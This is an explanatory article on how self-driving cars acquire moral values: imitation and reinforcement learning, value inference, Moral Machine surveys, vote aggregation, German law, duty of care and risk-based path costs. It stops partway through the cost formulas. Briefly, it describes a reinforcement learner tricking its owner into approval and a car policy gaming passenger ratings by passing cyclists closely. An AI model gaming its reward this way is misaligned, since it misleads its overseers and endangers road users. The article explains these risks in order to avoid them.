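# Teaching moral values to self-driving cars and deciding when those values should override learned driving

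## How a car learns to drive, and where moral values enter

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras, and often with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It plans a path a few seconds ahead, then steers, brakes and accelerates to follow it. Engineers once wrote rules by hand for much of this planning. Increasingly, a neural network does the planning, using what it learned from recorded driving and practice in simulation. Giving such a car moral values means getting it to treat the people inside and around it in ways that humans would judge acceptable, in ordinary traffic as much as in the rare moments before a crash.

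A car's *driving policy* is the learned function that turns what the car senses into a planned path or a control command. Its *prior driving behaviour* is what the policy learned about driving before anyone added a moral signal, including its habits about speed, distance and who gives way.

Cars with nobody at the wheel already depend on learned policies. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles this way, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and a generative model proposes their paths. Tesla trains an "end-to-end" network, which turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, on video of human driving, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, has carried the public in Austin since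 September 2026 and in Dallas since November, Teslarati reported in *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). But in the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still require a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. The Chinese operator Pony.ai claims in *Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0, a Self-Improving Physical AI Engine for Autonomous Driving* (2026) that its learning system already serves its whole driverless fleet. The British start-up Wayve, which also builds end-to-end networks, still had a human supervisor behind the wheel when it opened its London service in September 2026. The supervisor briefly took control near Big Ben during a press demonstration, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*.

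### Learning by copying

The usual starting point is *imitation learning*. Engineers collect a great many recorded moments of driving. Each one pairs an observation (camera images, the car's own speed, the route instruction) with what a competent driver did next. They then adjust the network until its output lies close to the driver's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, write the objective as

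$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $o_i$ is one observation, $y_i$ is the action or path the driver chose, and $\pi_\theta$ is the driving policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the policy's output departs from the driver's. In words: find the weights that make the average departure, over all $N$ examples, as small as possible.

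Nothing in that loss refers to people. When $L$ measures the distance between the planned path and the driver's path, a plan that runs half a metre too far left gets the same loss whether that half metre is empty asphalt or has a cyclist in it. Suppose some drivers in the data swing wide round cyclists and others squeeze past, in situations that look alike to the network. If the loss squares the distance, the output with the lowest loss is the average of their paths, which leaves a gap that perhaps no driver or engineer would have chosen. Policies that generate several candidate paths can avoid this averaging, but they still reproduce close passes roughly as often as the drivers made them.

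Imitation also has technical weaknesses that matter morally. Yang and colleagues point out that small errors add up once the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. A slight drift from the lane centre puts the car somewhere the recorded drivers seldom were, so the next output is a little worse, and eventually the car leaves the road. The recordings contain few examples of recovery from such a position because good drivers rarely get into one. Two paths can also be equally close to the driver's even though one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking.

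### Moral choices nobody wrote down

A car with one passenger drives at 50 km/h down a street with parked cars along the right-hand side. A cyclist rides in the adjacent lane to the left, and a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars 12 metres ahead of the car.

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so its *time to collision*, the seconds left before impact if everyone keeps the same speed and path, is about 0.86 seconds. Suppose the car needs 0.2 seconds to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, then slows at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on dry asphalt. It travels 2.8 metres before it starts braking. It then needs another 12.1 metres to stop, but only 9.2 remain, so it hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Steering left while braking might avoid the pedestrian, but it would take the car towards the cyclist.

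At 40 km/h in the same scene, the car travels 2.2 metres during the delay and 7.7 while braking, and stops about two metres short. No dilemma arises, and the cyclist is not involved. The choice between 40 and 50 km/h past a row of parked cars determines whether the pedestrian gets hurt in this scene, though hardly anyone would call it a moral decision and it appears in the training data only as a habit.

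Much prior driving behaviour has this character. Passing a cyclist closely saves the passenger a few seconds but endangers and frightens the cyclist. Late braking at a crossing does not inconvenience the passenger, but the person waiting to cross cannot tell whether the car will stop. Yielding is perhaps the clearest case. If human drivers have found that pedestrians step back when a car keeps rolling, a policy that copies those drivers will keep rolling too, and it will look competent because nobody gets hit. PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?*, written after a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, already pointed out that most of a car's decisions are mundane and social, such as how long to wait before honking at a driver who has not moved off at a green light.

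A self-driving car that brakes early and often can injure the people inside it. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, which relays a TechCrunch investigation of US workplace-safety data, describes dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in a single year, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there. The records are incomplete and cover test drivers rather than paying passengers, so they give no rate of injury for the public. They do show that lowering the threshold for braking involves a trade-off, because it protects people on the road from missed hazards but exposes people in the car to more false alarms. Anyone who sets the threshold, or lets the car learn it from data, has acted on a *moral preference*, a judgement that one way of treating the people affected by a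 manoeuvre is better than another.

### Rewards and post-training

Once a policy has learned to drive by imitation, engineers refine it. Yang and colleagues call this stage *post-training* and define it as any refinement that uses supervision beyond the original recordings. One main form is *reinforcement learning*, in which the policy improves by trial and error, mostly in simulation.

Reinforcement learning has four elements. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed and where everyone else is. The *action* is what the policy does in that state. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as a penalty for a collision or a small bonus for progress along the route. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that $R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Training shifts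 the policy towards actions with a high expected return.

The discount factor $\gamma$ looks purely technical, but it can determine whether the car risks injuring someone. Say the policy takes ten steps a second, earns 1 point for each step of progress, and loses 100 points in a collision. Driving on carries a 50% chance of a collision in two seconds, or twenty steps. Stopping earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$, driving on earns about 18 points of progress against an expected collision penalty of about 41, so stopping is better. With $\gamma=0.9$, the progress is worth about 9 points and the expected penalty is only about 6, so driving on is better. These numbers are contrived, and engineers normally keep $\gamma$ close to 1.

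Real reward functions mix more components, typically collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, progress and smoothness. Yang and colleagues report that engineers usually tune the weights by hand, that a combined score can rise because the policy exploits an easy component, and that the total can hide trade-offs between safety and progress. They also note that fixed rules often miss whether a car has timed a yield well. The weight on progress relative to the weight on near misses in effect sets how much risk to other people the car will accept to make progress, though the engineer who chose it may have been thinking only about getting the car to move off at junctions.

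Post-training can also use other signals, such as guidance from a stronger teacher model or people's choices between pairs of behaviours (preference optimisation). Alternatively, a separate scorer can pick among the paths the policy proposes, leaving the policy's weights unchanged, but this helps only if at least one of those paths is good.

Many of these methods add a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the prior driving behaviour, because a policy optimised only for a new reward can lose skills it already had. But the penalty applies to any departure, whether the policy is forgetting a skill or dropping a bad habit. A policy that learned from human drivers to pass cyclists closely is therefore penalised for giving them more room.

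### Value learning, and why a car is a hard case

*Value learning* means inferring what people want from their behaviour or judgements, instead of writing it all down beforehand. The idea has a longer history in the theory of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses an example to distinguish it from plain reinforcement learning. An owner keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner may come to seek the word itself, but a value learner treats the word as a clue to something else it is supposed to care about, so it would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying it.

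The same gap can appear in a self-driving car. If passengers' ratings of their rides serve as the reward, a policy can raise them by passing cyclists without slowing down, since passengers notice hard braking sooner than a frightened cyclist outside. If the ratings were instead treated only as evidence about good driving, their omission of the cyclist's experience would be a reason to discount them.

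A commenter under the notes doubted that the distinction survives in practice. The commenter argued that a system that predicts which actions would earn approval ends up with the same target as one that seeks approval, because it cannot separate the label from the hidden value behind it. The reply was that a system gains nothing by tampering with the label if its model treats the label as a *consequence* of that value. This seems right in theory, but engineers would have to build that model into the system, because a network fit to ratings in the ordinary way doesn't have one.

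People can also drive differently from how they think they should. A driver who passes cyclists closely may well agree, if asked, that cyclists deserve more room, but imitation learning uses only the driver's behaviour.

Three features of driving make this harder than it would be for, say, a system that recommends films. The first is time. Aaron Steinfeld, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told PBS that a pilot who takes over from an autopilot usually has time to work out what is happening, while a driver may have a second or two. In the pedestrian scene above, there is less than one second. Computers react faster than people, but Waymo reports that the vision-language models it uses to reason about unusual scenes are too slow for real-time control. One of the faster systems in the survey by Yang and colleagues, a driving model that does reason, has a delay of 99 milliseconds, during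 which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Any moral weighing that takes longer has to be done beforehand and its result stored in the policy's weights or in a rule.

Mistakes are also more serious for a car than for a chatbot, whose user can ask for another answer. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a car has no reload button and has to live with the consequences. Developers therefore can't let a car learn about pedestrians by trial and error on real ones.

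The third difficulty is missing data, because recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful. The Decoder reported in February 2026, in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, that Waymo had built a simulator partly to explore situations its fleet had never observed, including a tornado and an elephant on the road. It noted that the company had published no independent evaluation. A simulator can reproduce the physics of the pedestrian between the parked cars a million times, but it can't determine whether the car should have gone towards the cyclist. Somebody has to make that judgement, and human driving records contain few deliberate examples to learn it from, since a driver with 0.86 seconds mostly reacts. Reinforcement learning may not fill the gap, because it strengthens only actions that the policy tries. Yang and colleagues observe that imitation-trained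 policies tend to stay near the demonstrations, so a manoeuvre that no recorded driver made may never be tried and scored.

### Inside the policy or beside it

Engineers can train moral values into the driving policy, so that the values shape every path it proposes, or they can leave the policy as it is and add an *override*, a component that replaces the policy's command with its own. An override needs a *trigger*, the condition that puts it in control, and a *fallback manoeuvre*, the action it then takes, such as braking to a stop in lane. Control engineers have long paired a complicated controller with a simpler, trusted one in this way, and they call this arrangement the Simplex design.

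Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes cars that already have both a policy trained with rewards and penalties in simulation and a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths the policy generates. In August 2026, Waymo called that layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision, and listed physical constraints and traffic laws as the limits. The layer resembles a moral override, but Waymo does not say that it weighs one person's injury against another's. Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has long experience behind that claim, but it also competes with companies that are betting on such systems.

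In this scene, values inside the policy can slow the car to 40 km/h before anyone steps out, which helps the pedestrian more than anything the car does afterwards. But those values are spread across a network's weights, so an engineer cannot read them directly, and the emergency that would test them hardly ever occurs in training. An override is easier to inspect, but if it waits until a collision is imminent, it has to work with the speed and position the policy chose. At 50 km/h with 12 metres left, even a perfect brake command still results in an impact at 24 km/h.

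The override can also cause a collision that the policy would have avoided. Suppose the policy has detected that the cyclist is well behind and has begun steering left round the pedestrian. A trigger set at one second to collision fires at 0.86 seconds, and the fallback manoeuvre straightens the wheels and brakes in lane, so the car hits the pedestrian. Raising the trigger to three seconds gives the brakes time to work, but it also makes the trigger fire on many ordinary approaches to a queue at a red light, because a driver braking gently from 50 km/h starts about 2.8 seconds from the car in front.

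## Choosing whose moral judgements the car should learn

Engineers have to get moral values from somebody before they can build them into the driving policy or a separate override. They can infer the values from how people drive, survey the public, combine many people's answers with a voting algorithm, or start from the law and the advice of expert commissions. These sources conflict on some questions. For example, people who took the largest survey strongly favoured saving the young before the old, but German law forbids a car to weigh people's ages.

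### Inferring values from driving records

A company with cars on the road already has driving records. They come from drivers who had something at stake, and they include ordinary situations that no questionnaire covers, such as deciding how far to creep forward at a blind junction. Researchers call value learning from behaviour alone *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it works backwards from what people do to a reward function.

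The trouble is that one piece of behaviour fits many different wants. Say a driver comes up behind a cyclist. She can wait four seconds for a break in the oncoming traffic and pass wide, or squeeze past now. She squeezes past. Let $w$ be the number of seconds she would give up to spare the cyclist a fright. Here are three explanations of what she did:

- She is indifferent. Her $w$ is 1, and waiting would cost her 4 seconds.
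- She made an error. Her $w$ is 10, but she misjudged the gap and thought there was only a one-in-five chance of frightening the cyclist. The expected cost looked like 2 seconds, which is less than 4.
- She was in a hurry. Her $w$ is 10 and she judged the gap correctly, but she was late, so each second of delay felt like three. Waiting felt like 12 seconds, which is more than 10.

The recording is the same in all three cases. But a car that learns $w=1$ will squeeze past in the same spot, while a car that learns $w=10$ will wait if it judges gaps well and is never late.

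Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is simply to choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

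An observer who knows nothing about the planner can therefore go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by other researchers to quantify how badly. For any policy the observer follows, there is some reward function under which its *regret* (the shortfall from the best achievable outcome) is at least half of the worst possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A sensible account of the driver is long because it has to spell out her particular human biases. An account in which she wanted exactly what she did in every situation is shorter. For any sensible account, there is also a reversed one of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite and reliably fails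 to get it. They call these results semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could favour the right answer.

Imitation learning in effect assumes that the driver wanted to do exactly what she did, because its loss treats her path as the target. A common alternative assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones but make random mistakes. A method based on this assumption can treat an occasional close pass as a mistake. It can't do the same for a systematic habit, so if most drivers in a city squeeze past cyclists, it will infer that those drivers don't mind frightening cyclists.

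More recordings of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because each new one fits them all. To choose between them, engineers can add an assumption about people that comes from outside the data, such as that hurry distorts judgement. They can then learn something about a driver's values by comparing how she passes cyclists when she is late and when she isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so the assumptions may be widely shared. Engineers already know something about people, so the values they infer from driving won't be arbitrary in practice, but those values will depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the driving records.

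### Asking the public

Surveys can ask about emergencies, which driving records hardly capture. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Machine experiment* that drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have noticed one.

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in total. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, and it rose with the number of pedestrians.

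The third and fourth surveys also asked people what they would buy. In the third, participants imagined riding with a family member and still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. In the fourth, participants each divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

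Participants mostly opposed regulation, the usual remedy when everyone wants others to make a sacrifice. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often. That conclusion depends on how well people in 2015 could predict whether they would buy a product they had never seen, and the researchers warned that attitudes might change. The conclusion also fits private cars better than robotaxis, whose passengers don't choose the algorithm.

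In the surveys, the same people gave different answers when asked what cars should do and what they would buy, so anyone training a car has to decide which answer to treat as the moral preference. The first question seems the better guide to values because it asks people to consider everyone on the road, while the second mostly measures self-interest. But a company that sells cars has a commercial reason to favour the second.

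#### The Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues took the survey approach much further with the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw what would happen if a car with failed brakes stayed on course or swerved, and clicked on the outcome they found preferable. Each session had 13 such dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 were divided equally among six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and the number of lives. The software also randomised whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would survive if the car did nothing.

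For each contrast, the researchers calculated how much more often respondents spared characters with one attribute than with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scenes. For age the difference was 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group roughly three times in four. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

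Respondents' age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference, and none of these reversed a preference. Country made more. The researchers grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Main members | How its answers stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference than the Southern cluster for humans over pets |
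| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

Some differences followed national conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with greater economic inequality were more willing to save the rich character over the poor one. A developer who trained a car on local answers would build local inequality into it, which is a reason to treat an average of public answers as evidence about values rather than as the values themselves. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, similarly complained in Scientific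 American's *Survey Polls the World* that some public answers were plainly unethical, such as putting dogs before criminals.

Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was not representative, because visitors chose to take part. They also noted that the scenarios made it certain who would live or die, and that the car knew for certain who was a child and who was a doctor, which no real car does. Participants never had to decide how much risk to a cyclist is acceptable to avoid a pedestrian, which is the kind of choice a car usually faces.

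#### Whether forced choices create preferences

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) objects that the Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a car should ignore gender. In the main experiment, with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, some participants had to choose whom cars should be programmed to kill, such as men or women, or old or young people. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally. The forced choices reproduced the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

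In a reply published beside Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team noted that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately but be much less popular. Bigman and Gray had already partly addressed this objection in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, the share choosing equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% on gender, but 53.1% of people now preferred to spare those who were obeying the law.

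The team also had unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, Moral Machine users could adjust sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning that it shouldn't matter at all. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender and fitness. It was also the most common setting for social status, although the same users' choices had favoured the rich. It was not the most common setting for age, where most people moved the slider towards saving the young or left it there.

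The sliders provide better evidence than the forced choices, but each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own earlier answers, which probably pulled the final settings towards those answers. The team reduced this problem by looking separately at people who had moved each slider, and found much the same pattern. Both methods therefore support leaving gender, fitness and status out of a car's decisions. Their results differ on age, where the answer seems to depend on the question. A forced choice measures which way people would break a tie if the car had to break it, but not whether they want the car to use age as a tie-breaker.

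### Combining millions of votes

Even with a perfect survey, a car would have to reconcile millions of conflicting opinions in less than a second. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that does the slow part of this beforehand. It uses 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices from 1,303,778 people, and represents each possible outcome $x$ with 23 numbers, such as how many women or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

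They first learn a model of each voter. Voter $i$ has a list of weights $\beta_i$, one for each feature, and an outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights, $\beta_i^{\top}x$. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to the scores. The probability that the voter prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is then

$$P(x \succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i^{\top}(x-z)\big)$$

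where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the two outcomes have equal scores, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as $x$ pulls ahead. For each voter the computer finds the weights that make that person's actual answers most probable.

Next, they average the voters' weights into a single list, $\hat\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \beta_i$. In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with $\hat\beta$ and picks the one with the highest score, which takes a few multiplications.

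Voting rules often disagree with one another, but under this model the outcome with the highest average score provably wins or ties for first place under every rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for moving up somebody's ranking. With some of these rules, the car's choice also stays the same if an option it would not have chosen, such as steering right, becomes impossible.

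The proof applies to the averaged model, though, and averaging can produce a choice that most voters reject. For example, three voters might judge a car that must either kill two pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger. Two of them give each death a weight of −1, so killing the pedestrians scores −2, sacrificing the passenger scores −1, and they would sacrifice the passenger. The third gives each pedestrian −0.2 and the passenger −3, so the scores are −0.4 and −3, and this voter would kill the pedestrians. The average weights are about −0.73 per pedestrian and −1.67 for the passenger, which give scores of −1.47 and −1.67. The car therefore kills the pedestrians, though two of the three voters would not, because the third voter gives the passenger a much larger weight.

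Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often such disagreements arise. In 3,000 test dilemmas built from the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure what averaging loses, but not whether the individual models captured each person's judgements correctly. The researchers say they could not test this on the real data, since nobody knows how all 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma.

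The individual models are doubtful because the average voter answered about 14 questions, too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with only 10 features and 20 artificial voters, models learned from 30 answers per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 answers per voter. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across a million people. That should happen with random error, but not with a bias that many respondents share, such as the one towards high-status characters.

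An alternative is to ask fewer people more questions. Some of the same researchers applied the method to a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees decided which organisations should get donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models then predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. For a car, the equivalent might be a panel of cyclists, pedestrians, wheelchair users, bus drivers and passengers who take their time judging realistic scenes. Such a panel would know more than visitors to a website, but somebody would have to choose its members, and an overrepresented group could skew the result.

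*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the method by showing that many well-known voting rules still pick the best-supported outcome under other definitions of support, including simple majority preference. It left open how to stop people from voting strategically. Because larger weights count for more in an average, an organised group on a website could probably gain influence out of proportion to its size if its members answered every question on the basis of one feature.

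Noothigattu and colleagues meant the car to consult the vote only if it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do. They also question whether gender and profession should be among the features.

### Starting from law and expert commissions

Germany has gone furthest in answering that question officially. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, its transport minister appointed a commission in 2016 that included legal scholars, scientists, and industry and church representatives, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, which give human life priority over property and animals. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, the rules prohibit any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an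 unavoidable accident. They also forbid those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved.

The German government adopted an action plan on the rules in August 2017, and in 2021 parliament wrote the central one into the Road Traffic Act. Under section 1e, a car with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A car in Germany therefore could not lawfully use the Moral Machine's averaged weights for gender or age.

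Commissions have time to deliberate, can hear from people who would never visit a website, and can protect a minority that a majority would vote to sacrifice. They are also accountable, at least where a parliament adopts their work. But they leave hard cases open. Awad and colleagues note that the German rules take no clear position on sacrificing a few people to save many. They also warn that a government that refuses to give children special protection should expect a backlash the first time a car kills a child in a dilemma.

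A ban on personal features is also hard to apply. A car can comply by not distinguishing children from adults, because it then cannot favour the child. But a child at the roadside is more likely to run into the road, and an old person is more likely to die from the same impact. Slowing down for either seems like ordinary good driving, because it uses age to predict what might happen rather than to judge what a life is worth. These two uses of age are difficult to separate once a car calculates with the probability and severity of injury, because it will steer towards the young person if its estimate of injury is higher for the old one.

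In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed, among 20 recommendations, that cars should reduce the unequal dangers that different kinds of road user face. For example, they could drive more cautiously around pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more harm on the roads than they cause. A car's behaviour in a dilemma could then follow from how it distributes risk all the time, without a separate list of whom to save. This approach applies ethics to ordinary driving, which the surveys had left out, but somebody must still decide how much a car should slow down for a cyclist's benefit.

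#### The duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, thinks society has largely answered this question already. He and engineers at Ford published their proposal in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), and he explained it in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Drivers in the United States already owe other road users a *duty of care*, which traffic laws, court decisions and jury instructions have defined over a century. Under the proposal, a self-driving car would owe the same duty. It should obey traffic law unless it must break it to avoid a collision, and even then it must not endanger anyone else. If another person runs a red light in front of the car, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person, "without dragging anybody else into it".

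In the earlier scene with the pedestrian and the cyclist, the car would brake as hard as it can and stay out of the cyclist's way, even if it still hits the pedestrian. But the duty of care also includes driving at a prudent speed, so it applies before the pedestrian appears. Gerdes's talk abstract, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, lists the elements as acting reasonably, keeping a lookout and controlling speed and motion. Developers can train and test all of these in ordinary driving.

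Gerdes gives several reasons against having the car calculate who should be hurt. Law-abiding road users expect not to be harmed to resolve someone else's emergency. The car cannot know how others will react or how bad an impact will be. And a manufacturer whose car deliberately killed one person to save five would probably face heavy liability, which matters to Ford whether or not it settles the ethics. He also rejects copying human drivers who speed, so his proposal conflicts directly with imitation learning.

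Gerdes's proposal works best when one person has clearly broken the rules and the alternative is certain harm to a bystander. Real choices are often less clear-cut. Suppose steering slightly left would cut the chance of hitting the pedestrian from 90% to 20%, but raise the chance of touching the cyclist from zero to 1%. If any added risk to the cyclist is a breach of duty, the car has to stay on course and will very probably hit the pedestrian. If a 1% risk is compatible with reasonable care, the car should steer left, but then somebody has to decide where reasonable care ends, whether at 1%, 5% or 10%. That requires comparing risks between people, which Gerdes hoped to avoid. The proposal also gives less guidance when a tyre bursts or a tree falls, because nobody has violated a duty and there is no one with whom to "resolve the conflict".

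More recent work has moved towards everyday cases where obeying the law can conflict with other values. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) uses expert interviews to develop a framework for routine driving. It puts safety first, but lets a car depart from strict legality, within limits and for a good reason, when obeying the law would undermine other important values. The experts' judgements may differ from the public's, and a framework like this leaves others to define "a good reason".

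The disagreement with Gerdes affects what a car does when it comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. Under Gerdes's rule, the car has no grounds to cross the line because no collision threatens, so it follows the cyclist until the line ends. The framework from the interviews could let it cross and pass with plenty of room. Human drivers also cross the line, but some squeeze past without crossing it. A developer who wants the car to cross rather than squeeze past cannot get that from driving records alone, and has to decide how much weight to give the cyclist's safety and comfort, the passengers' time and the legal line.

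## Turning moral judgements into a cost for each manoeuvre

A planner chooses between paths by comparing numbers, so it can consider a cyclist's safety, a passenger's time and a solid centre line only if somebody has given each one a weight. For safety, engineers can use an *ethical cost*, a number that the planner computes from the risks a manoeuvre poses to everyone involved and tries to keep low. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), at the Technical University of Munich, worked out such a cost in full in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

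The planner generates many candidate paths. For each one, it estimates the chance that the car will collide with somebody and how badly the collision would injure the people involved. It then sorts the paths into four levels of acceptability and follows the lowest-cost path in the most acceptable level that contains any. It repeats this process at every time step.

### From a path to a risk

The candidates differ in the car's position across the road and its speed. Geisslinger and colleagues generate them with a fixed geometric scheme but note that other methods would work, so a learned driving policy could also supply them.

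A neural network then predicts where the other road users will go. For each one, at each moment over the next few seconds, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread around it. The collision probability $p$ depends on how much of that spread the car's planned position covers, given the size and shape of the car and the other road user.

The planner also needs the *harm*, which is the estimated severity of injury if a given collision happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. For road user A in a collision with B, it first calculates how much the impact changes A's velocity, and then converts that change into harm:

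$$u=\sqrt{v_B^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_A^2}\qquad\quad \Delta v_A=\frac{u\,m_B}{m_A+m_B}\qquad\quad H_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed, $\alpha$ is the angle of the collision and $u$ is the two parties' relative speed. In the earlier scene, the car hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. If the car weighs 1,500 kg and the stationary pedestrian weighs 75 kg, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 23 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h, so the lighter party suffers most of the harm.

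$H$ is the probability of an injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse. The coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_{\text{area}}$ (which depends on where the impact lands) come from a statistical fit to American crash records, with one set for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Harm can rise steeply with the change in speed. With invented values of $c_0=5$, $c_1=0.1$ per km/h and $c_{\text{area}}=0$, a change of 23 km/h gives a harm of 0.06, and a change of 46 km/h gives 0.40.

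These formulas don't include age or sex, although injury predictions based on crash records would probably be more accurate with them. Geisslinger and colleagues left out personal characteristics to comply with the ethics commissions and the law in many countries. Leaving out age keeps the planner from steering towards young people because they are harder to injure, but the car also won't give a frail man at the kerb the extra room he needs.

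They also declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, two crashes that are both almost certain to cause serious injury get almost the same harm value, even if only one would probably kill someone. Property damage doesn't count.

*Risk* is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, for one road user. Both factors change along a path, so the planner keeps the highest product:

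$$R=\max_t\; p(t)\,H(t)$$

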